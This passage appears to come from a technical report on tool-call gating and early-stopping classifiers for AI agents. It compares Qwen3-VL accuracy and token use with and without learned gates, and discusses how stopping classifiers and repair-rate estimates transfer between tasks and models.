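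The researchers trained some gates on the same five benchmarks they used for testing, and others on entirely different collections of image questions.

| Agent and gate | Average accuracy | Tokens used | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, no gate | 70.83% | 100% | 2.73 |
| Trained on other benchmarks | 71.15% | 64% | 1.00 |
| Trained on the same benchmarks | 72.48% | 67% | 1.02 |
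| Qwen3-VL-235B, no gate | 75.22% | 100% | 1.34 |
| Trained on other benchmarks | 75.30% | 69% | 0.20 |
| Trained on the same benchmarks | 73.90% | 63% | not reported |

The gates saved about a third of the tokens on unfamiliar benchmarks without lowering average accuracy. Training the gates on the test benchmarks helped the smaller model but lowered the larger one's score by 1.32 points. The researchers suspect that useful calls were too rare in the larger model's runs for the gate to learn to recognise them.

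However, tools seem to contribute little on these benchmarks, so a gate can skip nearly all calls without choosing well. At a stricter threshold, the larger model made only one call per 20 questions and still scored 74.37%, less than a point below the unrestricted agent. The averages also don't show that the gate trained on other benchmarks lowered the larger model's accuracy by 1.4 and 1.2 points on two sets of high-resolution images, where tools may matter more.

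Telling the agent to control its own calls worked less well. When the smaller model had to judge whether each tool was worth using, it made more than twice as many calls and its accuracy fell to 60.0%.

Two tests suggest that a classifier that stops failing runs can also work on tasks similar to those it was trained on. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a hidden-state probe on GSM8K, and it worked almost as well on much harder competition problems as a probe trained on those problems. In *AgentStop* (2026), a classifier trained on one set of factual questions reached an AUROC of 0.66 on another, similar to a classifier trained on that second set. The AgentStop classifier did not transfer between a large and a small Qwen3 model, so a developer who changes the model would probably have to retrain the classifier.

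Even if a classifier transfers perfectly, the repair and break rates need to be measured again. Reitich showed that these rates can mislead even when the model and prompt stay the same. In one experiment, a model solved arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity after reading another model's solution. Average rates from all five levels predicted its accuracy on new problems to within about 0.8 points when the mix of levels stayed the same. When the new problems all came from a single level, the average error grew to 7.1 points. Separate rates for each level reduced the error to 3.8 points.
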